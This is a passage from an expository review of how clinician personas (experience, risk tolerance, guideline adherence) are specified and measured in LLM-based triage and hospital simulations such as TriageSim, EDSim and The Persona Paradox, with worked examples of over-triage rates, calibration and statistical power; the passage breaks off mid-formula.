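# Clinician personas in LLM simulations: do experience, risk tolerance and guideline adherence change behaviour?

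## Clinician personas and how their effects are measured

A clinician persona is a written description of a nurse or doctor that a developer gives to a language model so that the model will play that character. Researchers use personas to staff simulated clinics with people who should differ from one another, such as a nervous novice and a veteran who departs from protocol. They have to measure whether the personas do differ, because a model can write in the voice of an expert and still make the same decisions it would have made without the persona.

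### Agents and persona specifications

*A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) limits the term "agent" to systems that work in steps where one output affects the next, use tools, keep a memory, or split a job among several roles. This excludes a model that reads one case and returns one answer. A clinician agent is an agent that plays a nurse or doctor. In *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026), for instance, the simulated general practitioner can ask a question, examine the body, order a test, refer, diagnose or treat. A persona could change which questions such an agent asks without changing its final decision. Much of the evidence on personas comes from models that read a vignette (a short written case) and pick an answer. These results may not carry over to agents, because in *GPAgentBench-2K* clinical quality fell as the number of available actions grew from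 two to six.

The persona specification is the text that describes the character. It usually goes into the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the conversation starts. It can be a single sentence. *The Persona Paradox* (Abdullahi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) used "You are a" followed by a role, such as emergency department nurse, and held everything else fixed. Other researchers list attributes with levels. *TriageSim* (Srirag, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gave each simulated nurse a gender, an experience level, a risk tolerance (how willing the nurse is to risk missing a serious illness) and a degree of guideline adherence (how strictly the nurse follows the written protocol).

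The wording of a persona affects what a positive result would mean. Bai, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Consistent but Biased*, simulated a spine surgery department of seven agents and wrote the persona of its chair in two ways. One version set rules of conduct, for example that an autocratic chair must decide quickly and reject junior colleagues' objections. The other described only temperament, such as self-esteem that depended on being right. An agent that acts in character from a description of temperament is better evidence that personas work, because an agent that obeys a rule has only followed an instruction. The temperament-only version kept 57% of the autocratic persona's effect on the decision to operate at once, and 76% of the effect of an avoidant persona. By this distinction, "strict guideline adherence" is close to an instruction, while "expert" doesn't specify any action.

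### Why people build these simulations

One reason to simulate clinical encounters is that privacy rules keep recordings of real triage conversations from most researchers, so Srirag and colleagues generated 814 synthetic ones for about $1,000. Simulated encounters can also be used for training. In *ResidencyRL* (2026), a clinical model practises on simulated patients, some of whom hide what is wrong with them. Developers also want to test tools before real patients use them. *DischargeBench* (2026) uses simulated patients with different levels of education to test models that explain hospital discharge. Simulations are also used to study workflow. *From Coordination to Personalization* (2025) models an emergency department under different policies for its nurses. In one scenario, low-performing nurses stick to easier tasks, and in another they ask for a replacement.

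When the simulated staff are language models with personas, these uses depend on the persona settings changing how the models behave. If "novice" and "expert" nurses behave alike, a corpus labelled as covering many kinds of nurse covers only one, and a model trained on it learns only that kind's habits. A triage tool that works equally well with both has been tested with only one kind of nurse. A workflow trial will find that the mix of staff makes no difference, and a hospital might mistake this for a finding about real staff.

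### Emergency triage and its two scales

Emergency triage sorts patients on arrival by how urgently they need care. It should take two to five minutes and is not meant to produce a diagnosis, according to the Australasian College for Emergency Medicine's *Guidelines on the Implementation of the Australasian Triage Scale in Emergency Departments* (2023). The nurse assigns an acuity level from 1 (most urgent) to 5 (least urgent). Most work on simulated triage nurses defines these levels using one of two scales.

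| Level | Emergency Severity Index | Australasian Triage Scale (longest wait) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Needs a lifesaving intervention now | Immediately life-threatening (none) |
| 2 | High-risk situation, new confusion, or severe pain or distress | Imminently life-threatening, time-critical, or very severe pain (10 minutes) |
| 3 | Stable, will need two or more kinds of resource | Potentially life-threatening (30 minutes) |
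| 4 | Stable, will need one | Potentially serious (60 minutes) |
| 5 | Stable, will need none | Less urgent (120 minutes) |

According to the Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023), 94% of US emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index (ESI). The nurse considers four questions in order: whether the patient needs a lifesaving intervention; whether the situation is high-risk; if neither, how many kinds of resource the patient will use; and whether vital signs, such as a racing pulse or low blood oxygen, call for a more urgent level. Any number of blood tests counts as one resource, and blood tests plus a chest X-ray count as two. The Australasian Triage Scale (ATS), unlike the ESI, sets waiting times. The patient's most urgent feature determines the ATS category.

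Both scales leave room for a persona to affect triage decisions. Deciding whether a situation is high-risk takes judgement, and the Emergency Nurses Association cites research that puts nurses' accuracy at that step at about 43%. A nurse with low risk tolerance should send more borderline patients to level 2. Under the ATS, however, the college tells clinicians to be cautious when in doubt, so a nurse agent that follows the protocol strictly will look risk-averse in doubtful cases, whatever its risk tolerance setting.

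### Counting triage errors

Over-triage means assigning more urgency than the reference label, which is the acuity level the scorer treats as correct, and under-triage means assigning less. The Department of Health and Aged Care's *Emergency Triage Education Kit* (2024), training material for Australian nurses, says that under-triage puts the patient at risk and over-triage does the same to others in the waiting room.

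The reference label may come from the answer key of a teaching case, from the level a real nurse recorded, or from what happened to the patient afterwards. *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023) used outcomes for 5.3 million visits to 21 Californian hospitals. For example, a level 3 patient who used fewer than two resources counted as over-triaged. By this standard, nurses over-triaged 28.9% of visits and under-triaged 3.3%. The standard relies on hindsight, because the nurse could not know at triage which tests the patient would need. Still, given these figures, an agent that over-triages 30% of cases is not obviously more cautious than an ordinary nurse.

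A small invented example shows the arithmetic. Ten patients arrive, and an agent triages all ten twice, once under each persona.

| | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference label | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Low risk tolerance | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| High risk tolerance | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

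With low risk tolerance, the agent over-triages D, E and G and under-triages C, so its over-triage rate is 3/10 = 0.30 and its under-triage rate is 1/10 = 0.10. With high risk tolerance, it over-triages only E and under-triages C and F, so the rates are 0.10 and 0.20. Raising risk tolerance therefore lowers over-triage and increases under-triage, as a designer would want from this setting.

These rates divide by all patients, as Sax and colleagues do, but many studies use other denominators. *The advanced machine learner XGBoost did not reduce prehospital trauma mistriage*, a study of injured patients, uses only two classes, major and minor, and defines the over-triage rate as the share of minor cases that the model called major. *Five Level Triage vs. Four Level Triage in a Quaternary Emergency Department* defines it as the share of patients assigned high priority who did not need it. If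 levels 1 and 2 count as urgent in the example, the low-tolerance agent's over-triage rate is 2/7 = 0.29 under the first definition and 2/4 = 0.50 under the second. The mistake on patient G is no longer counted, because levels 3 and 4 are now in the same class. The mistake on patient F is no longer counted either, so both personas miss one in three urgent patients and no longer differ in under-triage. Two studies can therefore report different effects of the same persona setting only because they group triage levels or choose denominators differently.

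### Stated confidence, answer probability and calibration

Researchers use the word "confidence" for two quantities. Stated confidence is what the agent reports in words or numbers. The answer probability is the probability that the model assigns to the answer it gives. In *Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models* (2025), the researchers get the answer probability by restricting the reply to a single option number and reading off its probability. They get stated confidence by asking the model for its best guesses, with a percentage for each. Abdullahi and colleagues use answer probabilities, whereas the nurse agents in *TriageSim* log a stated confidence at every turn. An instruction to play an expert could easily change the model's stated confidence without changing its answer probabilities.

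Stated confidence is easier to collect because it doesn't require access to the model's internals, but it is poorly calibrated without further training, according to the review of methods in *Just how sure are you?* (2026). The stated values also tend to cluster. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled three small open models on mathematics problems and found that fewer than 5% of stated values were below 0.5. The models stated high values for wrong answers too. If clinician agents do the same, a persona can shift stated confidence only within a narrow range.

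Calibration is the match between confidence and the share of answers that are correct. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the $N$ answers into $B$ bins by confidence and takes, in each bin $b$, the gap between the share correct and the average confidence. The ECE is the average of those gaps, weighted by the number of answers $n_b$ in the bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\bigr|$$

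The low-tolerance agent above got six patients of ten right. Suppose it stated 0.9 for six patients and was right on four of them, and stated 0.7 for the other four and was right on two. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.23 and 0.20, and the ECE is 0.6 × 0.23 + 0.4 × 0.20 ≈ 0.22. Had it stated 0.6 for every patient, the ECE would have been zero, but nobody could have used its confidence to tell which six answers were right. Wang and colleagues make the general point that good calibration does not guarantee higher confidence in correct answers than in wrong ones. If a persona's confidence rises with its experience level, that is welcome only if its accuracy rises too.

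### From the setting to the behaviour

The intended level is the setting in the persona specification, for example "low risk tolerance". The realised behaviour is what the agent does, as measured by researchers. The model's description of itself can't replace that measurement. In *Scaling Personality Control in LLMs with Big Five Scaler Prompts* (2025), the trait level set in the prompt correlated with the model's score on a personality questionnaire, generally above 0.85. But *The Personality Illusion* (2025) compared self-reports with behavioural tasks and found that personas reliably affected the self-reports but hardly affected the behaviour.

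Separation is a difference in realised behaviour between intended levels that is larger than chance variation. In the ten-patient example, the two personas differ in over-triage on only two patients, D and G, and the low-tolerance agent over-triages both. If the setting had no effect and each disagreement were equally likely to go either way, both would go the same way half the time. McNemar's test, which Abdullahi and colleagues apply to matched cases, uses this reasoning. Its exact form needs six disagreements, all in one direction, for the p-value to fall below the customary 5% threshold.

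Chance variation is also considerable. Bai and colleagues ran each of 20 case reports through their simulated department three times. Without a persona, all three runs agreed in only half of the cases. With the autocratic persona, they agreed in 85%, but this is weak evidence of greater reliability because a chair who decides to operate immediately 93% of the time would make the same decision in all three runs 81% of the time by chance.

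When an attribute has three or more levels, the order of the results also matters. An effect is monotonic if the behaviour keeps rising, or keeps falling, from each level to the next. Spearman's rank correlation (ρ) measures this by ranking the intended levels and the measured values, then computing the ordinary correlation between the ranks. It runs from −1 (perfectly reversed) through 0 (no trend) to +1 (perfectly in order). Because ρ uses only ranks, it cannot show whether the differences between levels are large enough to matter. Three averages also fall into the intended order by chance one time in six, so a correct ordering of three levels is weak evidence without error bars. Even a set of nurse agents in perfect order could all be far too timid. *FATE-5* (2026), on personality traits, reports the distance between the target level and the level recovered as well as the trend.

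Researchers also need a control with no persona. In the rules version of the surgery simulation, the chair ruled to operate now in 93% of runs when autocratic, 52% when consultative and 2% when avoidant. With no persona, the chair did so in 57% of runs. The 5-point gap between this and the consultative result is well within chance (p = 0.68), so the consultative persona may have had no effect on this decision, even though its rate falls between the other two. Abdullahi and colleagues add a "helpful assistant" control, which helps separate the effect of a medical role from the effect of having any role.

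### Three claims about a persona setting

A setting can change behaviour without changing it in the intended direction, and it can do both without making the result resemble a real clinician of that kind. The avoidant persona clearly changed the chair's behaviour, from 57% of runs to 2%, but the chair followed one of its instructions much more than the other. The prompt told the chair to seek further evidence, and it put surgery off to order more tests in 95% of runs. The prompt also told it to prefer the non-operative option, but it chose conservative care in only 3% of runs, compared with 2% without a persona, and still planned surgery in 88%.

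Bai and colleagues point out that physicians do put off hard choices and that defensive medicine often means extra tests. This suggests that real avoidant surgeons may behave like the simulated ones, but they had no human department to compare with, and nobody can put the same patient through one department under four different chairs. Showing that a persona resembles real clinicians requires data on those clinicians, because a designer's intuition can be wrong. For example, the Emergency Nurses Association cites a study in which more experienced nurses tended to under-triage and less experienced ones to over-triage. Most designers would be pleased with a simulated expert that made fewer mistakes of both kinds, but it would not match the nurses in that study.

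## Checks inside a running simulation: the TriageSim nurse agents

Srirag and colleagues checked their nurse personas inside the simulation. The nurse agents had to question a patient, ask for measurements and settle on an acuity level, so a persona could affect behaviour at several points. The check is a small part of a paper about generating a speech corpus and wasn't designed as an experiment on personas, so it lacks several controls, and its results need some arithmetic before they can be used as evidence for or against an effect of any of the three settings.

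### How a conversation runs

Each conversation starts from one patient case. Of the 814 cases, 651 come from MIMIC-IV-ED, a database of de-identified emergency department visits at a Boston hospital. Each hospital record gives the main complaint, the vital signs, a pain score and the acuity level that the triage nurse chose. Another 66 cases come from the 2005 handbook for version 4 of the ESI, and 97 from the Australian *Emergency Triage Education Kit*. The handbook and kit cases are written in prose, so an emergency clinician converted them to the format of the hospital records.

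Two language models, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro, wrote the personas. A patient persona covers demographics (gender, country of origin, age group), speech (language proficiency, talkativeness, how often the patient hesitates, repeats words or says "um") and cognition (accuracy of recall, mental state, a tendency to drift off topic). Besides gender, a nurse persona has only experience, risk tolerance and guideline adherence. The researchers meant these three attributes to affect how the nurse words its questions, how it asks for vital signs and how readily it assigns an urgent level.

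Three agents then hold the conversation. The dialogue master has the complete record. It sets up the other two agents, keeps the conversation consistent with the case and gives the nurse a vital sign when asked, but otherwise does not share the record. The patient agent knows its persona, main complaint and pain level. The nurse agent gets its persona and a triage protocol, written as a structured prompt with criteria for each acuity level and a list of high-risk signs.

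The nurse agent has four possible actions: speaking to the patient, requesting a vital sign from the dialogue master, logging its current view of the case, and assigning the acuity level, which ends the conversation. At every turn, it logs any red flags (warning signs of serious illness), a provisional acuity level and its confidence. If it never assigns a final level, the conversation stops at a turn limit.

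Suppose the record describes a man with stomach pain, a pain score of 5 and a pulse of 112, whom the hospital's own nurse put at level 3. The nurse agent asks when the pain began and logs level 3 with no red flags. It then requests the pulse, receives 112 from the dialogue master, logs a red flag and decides on level 2. This counts as over-triage because the reference label is level 3, which an agent that never asked for the pulse would have matched. In this invented case, guideline adherence affects the over-triage rate by changing the number of checks, although risk tolerance is the setting meant to control that rate.

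The patient agent has no information about which symptoms usually accompany its complaint. If the nurse asks whether a chest pain spreads to the arm, the patient agent has to make up an answer, and the dialogue master can only check that answer against a record that probably doesn't include this detail. A nurse persona that asks about more serious symptoms might therefore cause the patient agent to report more of them, even though the real patient, whose acuity level supplies the reference label, may have had none of these symptoms.

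For each conversation, the researchers picked one of three models at random: Gemini, GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5. The conversations average about 11.5 utterances overall and about 10 for level 1 patients. There are 73 patients at level 1, 231 at level 2, 309 at level 3, 112 at level 4 and 89 at level 5.

### What the nurse settings did

Srirag and colleagues paired each nurse attribute with one measure of behaviour.

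| Attribute | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Experience level | Stated confidence in the final decision | Rose with experience, highest for experts |
| Risk tolerance | Over-triage rate | 0.40 at low tolerance, slightly lower at the other levels |
| Guideline adherence | Vital-sign checks per conversation | 2.88 for strict nurses, fewer for the others |

The two numbers in the table are the only ones the text gives for the nurses. The values for the other levels appear in a chart with 95% confidence intervals, and the researchers report no significance test for any of the three attributes. They also did not test a nurse without a persona. If such a nurse also over-triaged 40% of patients, setting risk tolerance to low would have changed nothing, and any small effect of the attribute would come from its other levels.

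The result for experience is the most orderly of the three and probably the least informative. The model that plays the expert also writes the expert's confidence, and without accuracy at each experience level, we can't tell whether the experts' higher confidence was justified. The published results cover only the final turn, but the turn-by-turn logs could help answer this. If expert nurses already state higher confidence on the first turn, before they have learned anything about the patient, the extra confidence comes from the persona. If the gap appears only later in the conversation, the experts may be asking better questions.

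The averages suggest that guideline adherence changed how many vital signs the nurses checked. The number of checks is a fairly sensitive measure. If it varied between conversations with a standard deviation of 1.5, and a third of the conversations had strict nurses, a difference of about 0.36 checks would be detected four times in five. It is less clear that more checks mean stricter adherence. The hospital records hold five vital signs (temperature, pulse, breathing rate, blood oxygen and blood pressure), and the strict nurses asked for about three of them. But the ESI doesn't require a full set. Vital signs are its last step, and a nurse who follows it to the letter can often assign level 1 or 2 before measuring anything. In TriageSim, 304 of the 814 patients have those labels. A better measure would be how often the final level follows from the protocol, given what the nurse had found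 out by then. And if the persona text for a strict nurse mentions vital signs, the count is evidence only that the model followed an instruction.

The researchers call the effect of risk tolerance minimal, but they give no rate for under-triage, which the setting should also affect. Over-triage rates at the other levels were only slightly below 0.40, so even nurse agents with a high tolerance for risk seem to have over-triaged well over a quarter of their patients. The rate for real nurses in the Californian study was 28.9%, though that study used a different kind of reference label. Most of the agents' caution comes from something other than the risk tolerance setting.

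### Why the patient setting worked better

The patients' disfluency setting gave a much clearer result, showing that the same models did respond to a persona attribute in the same conversations. The researchers counted filled pauses, repetitions, substitutions, insertions and speech errors per 100 tokens (words or parts of words). This rate had a Spearman correlation of 0.57 with the intended level of disfluency. Repetitions followed the setting most closely (0.52), and filled pauses less so (0.33). Scores from a separate classifier, trained to recognise disfluent speech, had a correlation of 0.45.

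This 0.57 and the rise in nurse confidence don't together show that both controls work, because the 0.57 describes individual conversations and the rise describes group averages. Averages can follow the intended order even when the setting hardly correlates with behaviour in individual conversations. Suppose the over-triage rates were 0.40, 0.37 and 0.35 for low, medium and high risk tolerance, in three groups of equal size. The averages would fall in the intended order, but the correlation between risk tolerance and over-triage across individual conversations would be about −0.04.

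Disfluency is also easier for a persona to change than a triage decision. It is a feature of the text the model generates, and nothing else in the prompt discourages it. The patient can stumble on any word in a conversation that averages about 340 tokens, while the nurse makes only one final triage decision per conversation and has a protocol to consult. The disfluency result shows that the models can act on their personas, but it is weak evidence about whether a persona can change a clinical judgement.

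### How small an effect the corpus could detect

Suppose that risk tolerance has three levels and that the 814 conversations split evenly between them, which gives about 271 per level. If the conversations are independent, the 95% margin of error on a rate of 0.40 is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.40 \times 0.60}{271}} \approx 0.058,$$

or about 6 percentage points in either direction. The difference between two such groups has a larger margin, because both rates are uncertain. It comes to about 8 points, so an observed gap smaller than that would not be significant at the usual 5% threshold. (Anyone reading the chart should know that two error bars of 6 points stop overlapping only when the gap reaches 12. Bars that overlap a little can still belong to significantly different groups.)

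For a study to detect the gap reliably, the true gap must be even larger, because the observed gap will fall below it about half the time.

| True over-triage rates | Gap | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 and 0.37 | 3 points | 11% |
| 0.40 and 0.35 | 5 points | 23% |
| 0.40 and 0.32 | 8 points | 49% |
| 0.40 and 0.28 | 12 points | 84% |

A gap much under 12 points would therefore often go undetected. A "slightly higher" rate could occur if the setting does nothing, or if it has a real effect of 5 points. An effect of that size would matter to a hospital, because a department that sees 200 patients a day would give ten more of them an urgent label they don't need.

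These figures somewhat overstate the study's ability to detect differences. Its 814 conversations share 150 speakers, presumably nurses and patients together, so each nurse persona appears repeatedly. Conversations with the same nurse tend to be similar, so each adds less information than a conversation with a new nurse would. The usual correction divides the sample size by $1 + (m-1)r$, where $m$ is the number of conversations per nurse and $r$ is the correlation between them. If 75 of the speakers were nurses, each would have about 11 conversations, and even a correlation of 0.05 would reduce a group of 271 conversations to the equivalent of about 180 independent ones. The smallest gap the study could reliably detect would then grow from 12 points to about 14.

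Level 1 patients cause another, smaller problem, because no nurse can over-triage someone who is already in the most urgent category. If the rate of 0.40 counts all patients, the rate among those who could be over-triaged is about 0.44. A group of nurses that happened to see more level 1 patients would then look bolder than it was. If level 1 patients made up 7% of one group's patients and 11% of another's, the over-triage rates would differ by almost 2 points even if both groups behaved the same way, and the reported effect is also small.

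How the personas were created may matter more. A language model inventing a novice nurse may well make her cautious and strict about guidelines too, because those traits seem to go together. In that case, comparing novices with experts partly compares strict nurses with lax ones. Srirag and colleagues describe checks that each persona is consistent, but they don't say whether every level of one attribute appeared equally often with every level of the others. They report each attribute separately, so the published results can't rule out this overlap.

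Running the same cases under every setting would solve most of these problems. TriageSim has as many conversations as cases, so each patient seems to have met only one nurse, and differences between patients add noise to every comparison between nurses. With different patients in each group, an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 0.40 to 0.35 requires about 1,470 conversations per level, or some 4,400 for three levels. If each patient met both a low-tolerance and a high-tolerance nurse, and in 10% of cases only the low-tolerance nurse over-triaged while in 5% only the high-tolerance nurse did, about 470 patients would be enough to detect the same 5-point gap. Three levels would then require 1,410 conversations, which would cost less than $2,000 at TriageSim's price of roughly $1,000 for 814.

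### Which scale, and which label

An over-triage rate also depends on whether the nurse agent and the reference label use the same scale, and the posted versions of the paper differ on this. In one version, nurse agents used the ESI for the hospital records and the ESI handbook cases, and the ATS for the cases from the Australian kit, so the protocol always matches the label. In another version, the hospital cases were split at random between the two scales. Those records have ESI acuity levels, so in about 325 conversations, or 40% of the corpus, the nurse agent would use the ATS while the reference label is an ESI level.

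The same patient can correctly receive different levels on the two scales. A twisted ankle with moderately severe pain might need only an X-ray, which counts as one resource and makes it ESI level 4. Under the ATS, the pain alone could justify level 3. An agent that applied the ATS correctly would be recorded as over-triaging.

If the split was random, it would affect cautious and bold nurses about equally, so it couldn't create a false difference between them. It would add errors unrelated to the persona, which would make a real difference harder to see. It would also make 0.40 a poor measure of how cautious the agents are in absolute terms.

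Even with matching scales, the labels may be hard to reproduce from a conversation. Srirag and colleagues gave the finished transcripts to three other language models and asked them for the acuity level. They measured agreement with the labels using weighted Cohen's kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses and runs from 0 for chance agreement to 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.31 for ATS cases and 0.23 for ESI cases. The researchers take this as a sign that the clinical reasoning is difficult. That may be right, but the Boston nurse could see the patient, and a transcript with improvised symptoms can't contain everything she saw. Some of the 40% may therefore be disagreement with the label that no persona setting could remove. The paper doesn't report the nurse agents' own agreement with the labels, which would help to settle this.

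### How a protocol can crowd out risk tolerance

If a larger study also found a difference of only a few points, one plausible reason would be that the nurse agents had a triage protocol in their prompt. Protocols exist to make different nurses reach the same decision, so a brief description of an agent's temperament should have little effect on its decisions if it follows the protocol well.

The ESI leaves little room for a nurse's temperament to affect the triage level. According to StatPearls, an online medical reference, a patient who responds only to pain, or doesn't respond at all, belongs at level 1, so a timid nurse and a bold one will agree about that patient. At level 2, confusion usually shows in conversation, and the patient agent has information about its pain level. The nurse must still judge whether a situation is high-risk, but TriageSim's prompt lists high-risk signs. A nurse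 can miscount the resources that separate levels 3 to 5, but boldness has little to do with such mistakes.

There is some evidence that the nurse agents rarely overlooked a listed sign. An expert with more than five years in emergency settings read 50 of the conversations and marked the red flags. The expert agreed with 94% of the flags that the nurse agents had logged, and the agents had caught 96% of those that the expert found. If agents with every kind of persona notice the same signs, and the prompt ties those signs to acuity levels, the decision is nearly made before risk tolerance comes into it. (The researchers didn't break these figures down by persona, so this is a guess about all the nurses from a sample of them.)

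Over-triage from a cautious attitude should occur mainly when a level 3 patient looks as if they might belong at level 2. Each group of 271 conversations has about 103 level 3 patients. If roughly a fifth of them are borderline, and low risk tolerance moves half of those up to level 2, the over-triage rate rises by just under 4 points, or about ten patients. Most designers would call a setting with that much influence on borderline cases a success, yet it would produce a significant result in this corpus only about one time in seven. The protocol and the sample size are therefore partly the same explanation, because the protocol limits the effect to a few patients and the corpus is too small to show an effect in so few.

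The attributes can also conflict, for example when a nurse with high risk tolerance and strict guideline adherence is given a cautious protocol. If such nurses follow the protocol anyway, risk tolerance should affect behaviour more among nurses with loose adherence. The corpus is too small to test this, because three levels of each attribute make nine combinations with about 90 conversations each, and the margin of error on each rate would be 10 percentage points.

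A direct test would run the same cases with and without the protocol in the prompt, at each level of risk tolerance. If the protocol keeps the nurses' triage decisions similar, those decisions should differ more without it. The full difference might not appear, since the models were trained on text about the ESI and could apply it from memory. If the decisions don't differ any more without the protocol, even with many more cases, the explanation must be the persona or the model.

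### The models' own attitude to risk

The model itself is a plausible cause, because language models seem to have attitudes to risk even without a persona. In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, which are the same as, or closely related to, the three used in TriageSim. In their triage task, each model was given a patient's signs and symptoms, rated the severity of the case and then assigned an ESI level. The two answers together help show whether a model chose an urgent level because it rated the case as severe or because it was cautious about a case it rated as moderate.

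Sun and colleagues repeated each of three cases 30 times, clearing the model's memory in between. They grouped the answers by the severity the model had reported and counted how often it chose its most common acuity level for that severity. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro did so 100% of the time, GPT-5.2 91% and Grok 4 only 66%. In further trials with varied cases, the researchers ranked the models from most cautious to boldest. For all of the six models except Grok 4, the order was the same in triage as in steering a drone and investing money. Most of the models also fell within a narrower range of attitudes than the 100 people who did the same tasks.

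None of these models had a persona, so the study doesn't show that their attitudes are hard to change with one. It does make the weak result in TriageSim less surprising. A line about risk tolerance has to move a model away from a very consistent default, and a simulated staff that draws on three such models may start out less varied than a human staff.

TriageSim pools its results across three models. The researchers chose the model at random for each conversation, so no persona level should have far more than its share of the most cautious model. But pooling can hide a persona effect that occurs in only one model. If low risk tolerance raised over-triage by 12 points in one model and had no effect in the other two, the pooled gap would be 4 points. Analysing each model separately would leave about 90 conversations per level, enough to detect only gaps of about 20 points or more.

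If a model nearly always gives the same patient the same triage level, a change of level after a change of persona is unlikely to be chance. This consistency also makes running each case under both personas even more efficient. It may not hold fully for TriageSim's nurses, because their conversations can vary between runs, unlike a fixed list of symptoms.

### EDSim, where the acuity level is fixed in advance

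Other developers have taken the triage decision away from the language model altogether. Wu, Ledingham and colleagues (2026), in *EDSim*, simulated the emergency department of a large Canadian trauma centre, with patients, triage nurses, bedside nurses and physicians who move around a copy of the hospital's floor plan. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, drives the agents. The triage nurse calls patients in and talks to them about their symptoms, but the conversation doesn't determine their acuity level. Each patient arrives with a level on the Canadian Triage and Acuity Scale, which also runs from 1 to 5, and the simulator derives it from the patient's complaint. (One later passage describes the nurse as reaching the score through conversation, but the account of the method is explicit that the level exists beforehand.)

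The researchers did this because they wanted to study how patients move through the department, for which a realistic mix of acuity levels is enough, and because they didn't consider language models reliable enough at assigning the levels. Agents that relied on the model alone also acted inconsistently, so Wu and colleagues added firm rules. For instance, triage nurses stay in the triage room, and patients may not start conversations because they tended to stray into irrelevant topics.

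EDSim's triage nurse passes on an acuity level that already exists. This is a sensible way to simulate patient flow, but it means EDSim cannot test whether a nurse's risk tolerance affects triage. TriageSim's protocol, by contrast, leaves a persona some influence over borderline patients. If EDSim nurses with different levels of risk tolerance reported identical acuity levels, the result would follow from the design and would not be evidence about the effect of personas.

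A nurse persona could still affect EDSim indirectly. The simulator sends a patient straight to the trauma bay when the language model detects words such as "gunshot" or "cardiac arrest", and a persona might affect what the patient mentions. A triage assessment also takes as long as the conversation does. EDSim's level 1 patients already waited a median of 127.5 minutes for a physician, compared with 8 minutes in the real hospital, and the researchers attribute this partly to the time that language model calls take. So a manager who replaced a bold triage nurse with a cautious, talkative one might well see waiting times rise because the conversations were longer, even though every patient would still have the same acuity level.

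## Changing only the role or the style on fixed cases

In *The Persona Paradox*, Abdullahi and colleagues gave the same models the same written cases under every persona, which the TriageSim researchers seem not to have done. The models couldn't ask questions or take measurements, so the experiment tests only the final decision. It shows that a few words about a clinician can change that decision, though often not in the direction the words suggest.

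### One sentence in the system prompt

Abdullahi and colleagues completed the sentence "You are a" with one of four roles: an emergency department physician, a bold emergency department physician, a cautious emergency department physician or an emergency department nurse. The controls were a helpful assistant and an unmodified system prompt.

They tested five medical models, MedGemma-27B and four versions of HuatuoGPT-o1 with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Only the HuatuoGPT-o1 models write out their reasoning before answering. All five are small or old by late-2026 standards.

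The triage cases came from two sets, the first covering 1,466 emergency department patients with a suspected stroke or transient ischaemic attack (a brief blockage that causes stroke symptoms). The second has 201 routine cases described by their symptoms. The model had to answer each case with a single letter standing for staying at home, routine care or emergency care. The researchers also used 466 patient questions designed to draw out unsafe advice, and added to each one that the patient had no access to proper care and that a friend had called the remedy fine.

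Using the same cases throughout makes small effects detectable. Suppose a new persona changes whether the model's answer is correct for 10% of the stroke patients. A net gain or loss of 25 patients, or 1.7 percentage points, would then be significant by McNemar's test. For the routine cases, the same calculation gives 10 patients, or 5 points. The models also ran at a setting that keeps their answers nearly the same from run to run. But each persona had only one wording, and testing more patients would not make up for that.

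### Three measures besides accuracy

Risk propensity is the share of all cases that the model labels as emergencies, whether or not they are. The name is a little misleading, because a high value means the model is cautious.

Risk sensitivity is the number of over-triage errors divided by the number of under-triage errors. If a model sends 60 of 100 patients to emergency care, over-triages 6 and under-triages 12, its risk propensity is 0.60 and its risk sensitivity is 0.5.

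The consistency rate is the percentage of readable answers in which the letter the model writes matches the letter to which it assigns the highest probability. Abdullahi and colleagues use it to study how a persona works. If consistency falls, the persona has affected the written answer more than the model's underlying preference, but if consistency holds steady, the preference itself has probably changed.

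This interpretation is poorly supported for the HuatuoGPT models. The usual method takes the probabilities before the model writes anything, so a mismatch may only mean the reasoning changed the answer. A stable rate is also ambiguous, because a model with 90% consistency under two personas might have given the same answers under both, or very different ones.

### Better on strokes, worse on routine cases

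Either emergency role raised accuracy on the stroke patients by up to about 20 points compared with the controls. The same roles often lowered accuracy on the routine patients. The main text gives this loss as about 10 points, but the abstract describes it as similar in size to the gain. Consistency rose by about 4 points on the stroke patients in the largest model and fell by about 20 points on the routine patients in some smaller models.

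Calibration error on the stroke patients also fell by about 20 points, but this may only reflect the gain in accuracy, since an overconfident model becomes better calibrated whenever it gets more answers right.

The researchers say that the two effects largely cancel out across all cases, leaving a modest improvement. That can't be right if the typical gain was 20 points. A 20-point gain on the 1,466 stroke patients would mean 293 more correct answers, and a 10-point loss on the other 201 patients would mean 20 more wrong ones, for a net gain of 16 points overall. Either the overall figure gives the two sets equal weight, or most of the gains on the stroke patients were far below 20 points.

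The emergency roles beat the helpful assistant, so merely having a role doesn't explain the gain. It is less clear whether the word "emergency" mattered or any medical role would have worked. Abdullahi and colleagues suggest that a persona suited to urgent cases fits routine ones poorly, but they didn't test a family doctor persona, which could have supported this explanation.

### Threshold and discrimination

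Accuracy can rise without the model getting better at recognising emergencies. For example, a persona that sends every patient to emergency care scores 90% if 90 of 100 patients are emergencies and 10% if only 10 are, even though it doesn't distinguish between patients in either case.

Signal detection theory, which comes from research on perception, separates two things that accuracy mixes together. Discrimination is how well the model tells emergencies from other cases. The threshold is how much evidence it needs before it calls something an emergency. Let $H$ be the share of emergencies that the model sends to emergency care, and $F$ the share of other patients that it sends there. With $z$ as the function that converts a share into a position on the normal curve, discrimination $d'$ and threshold $c$ are

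$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)].$$

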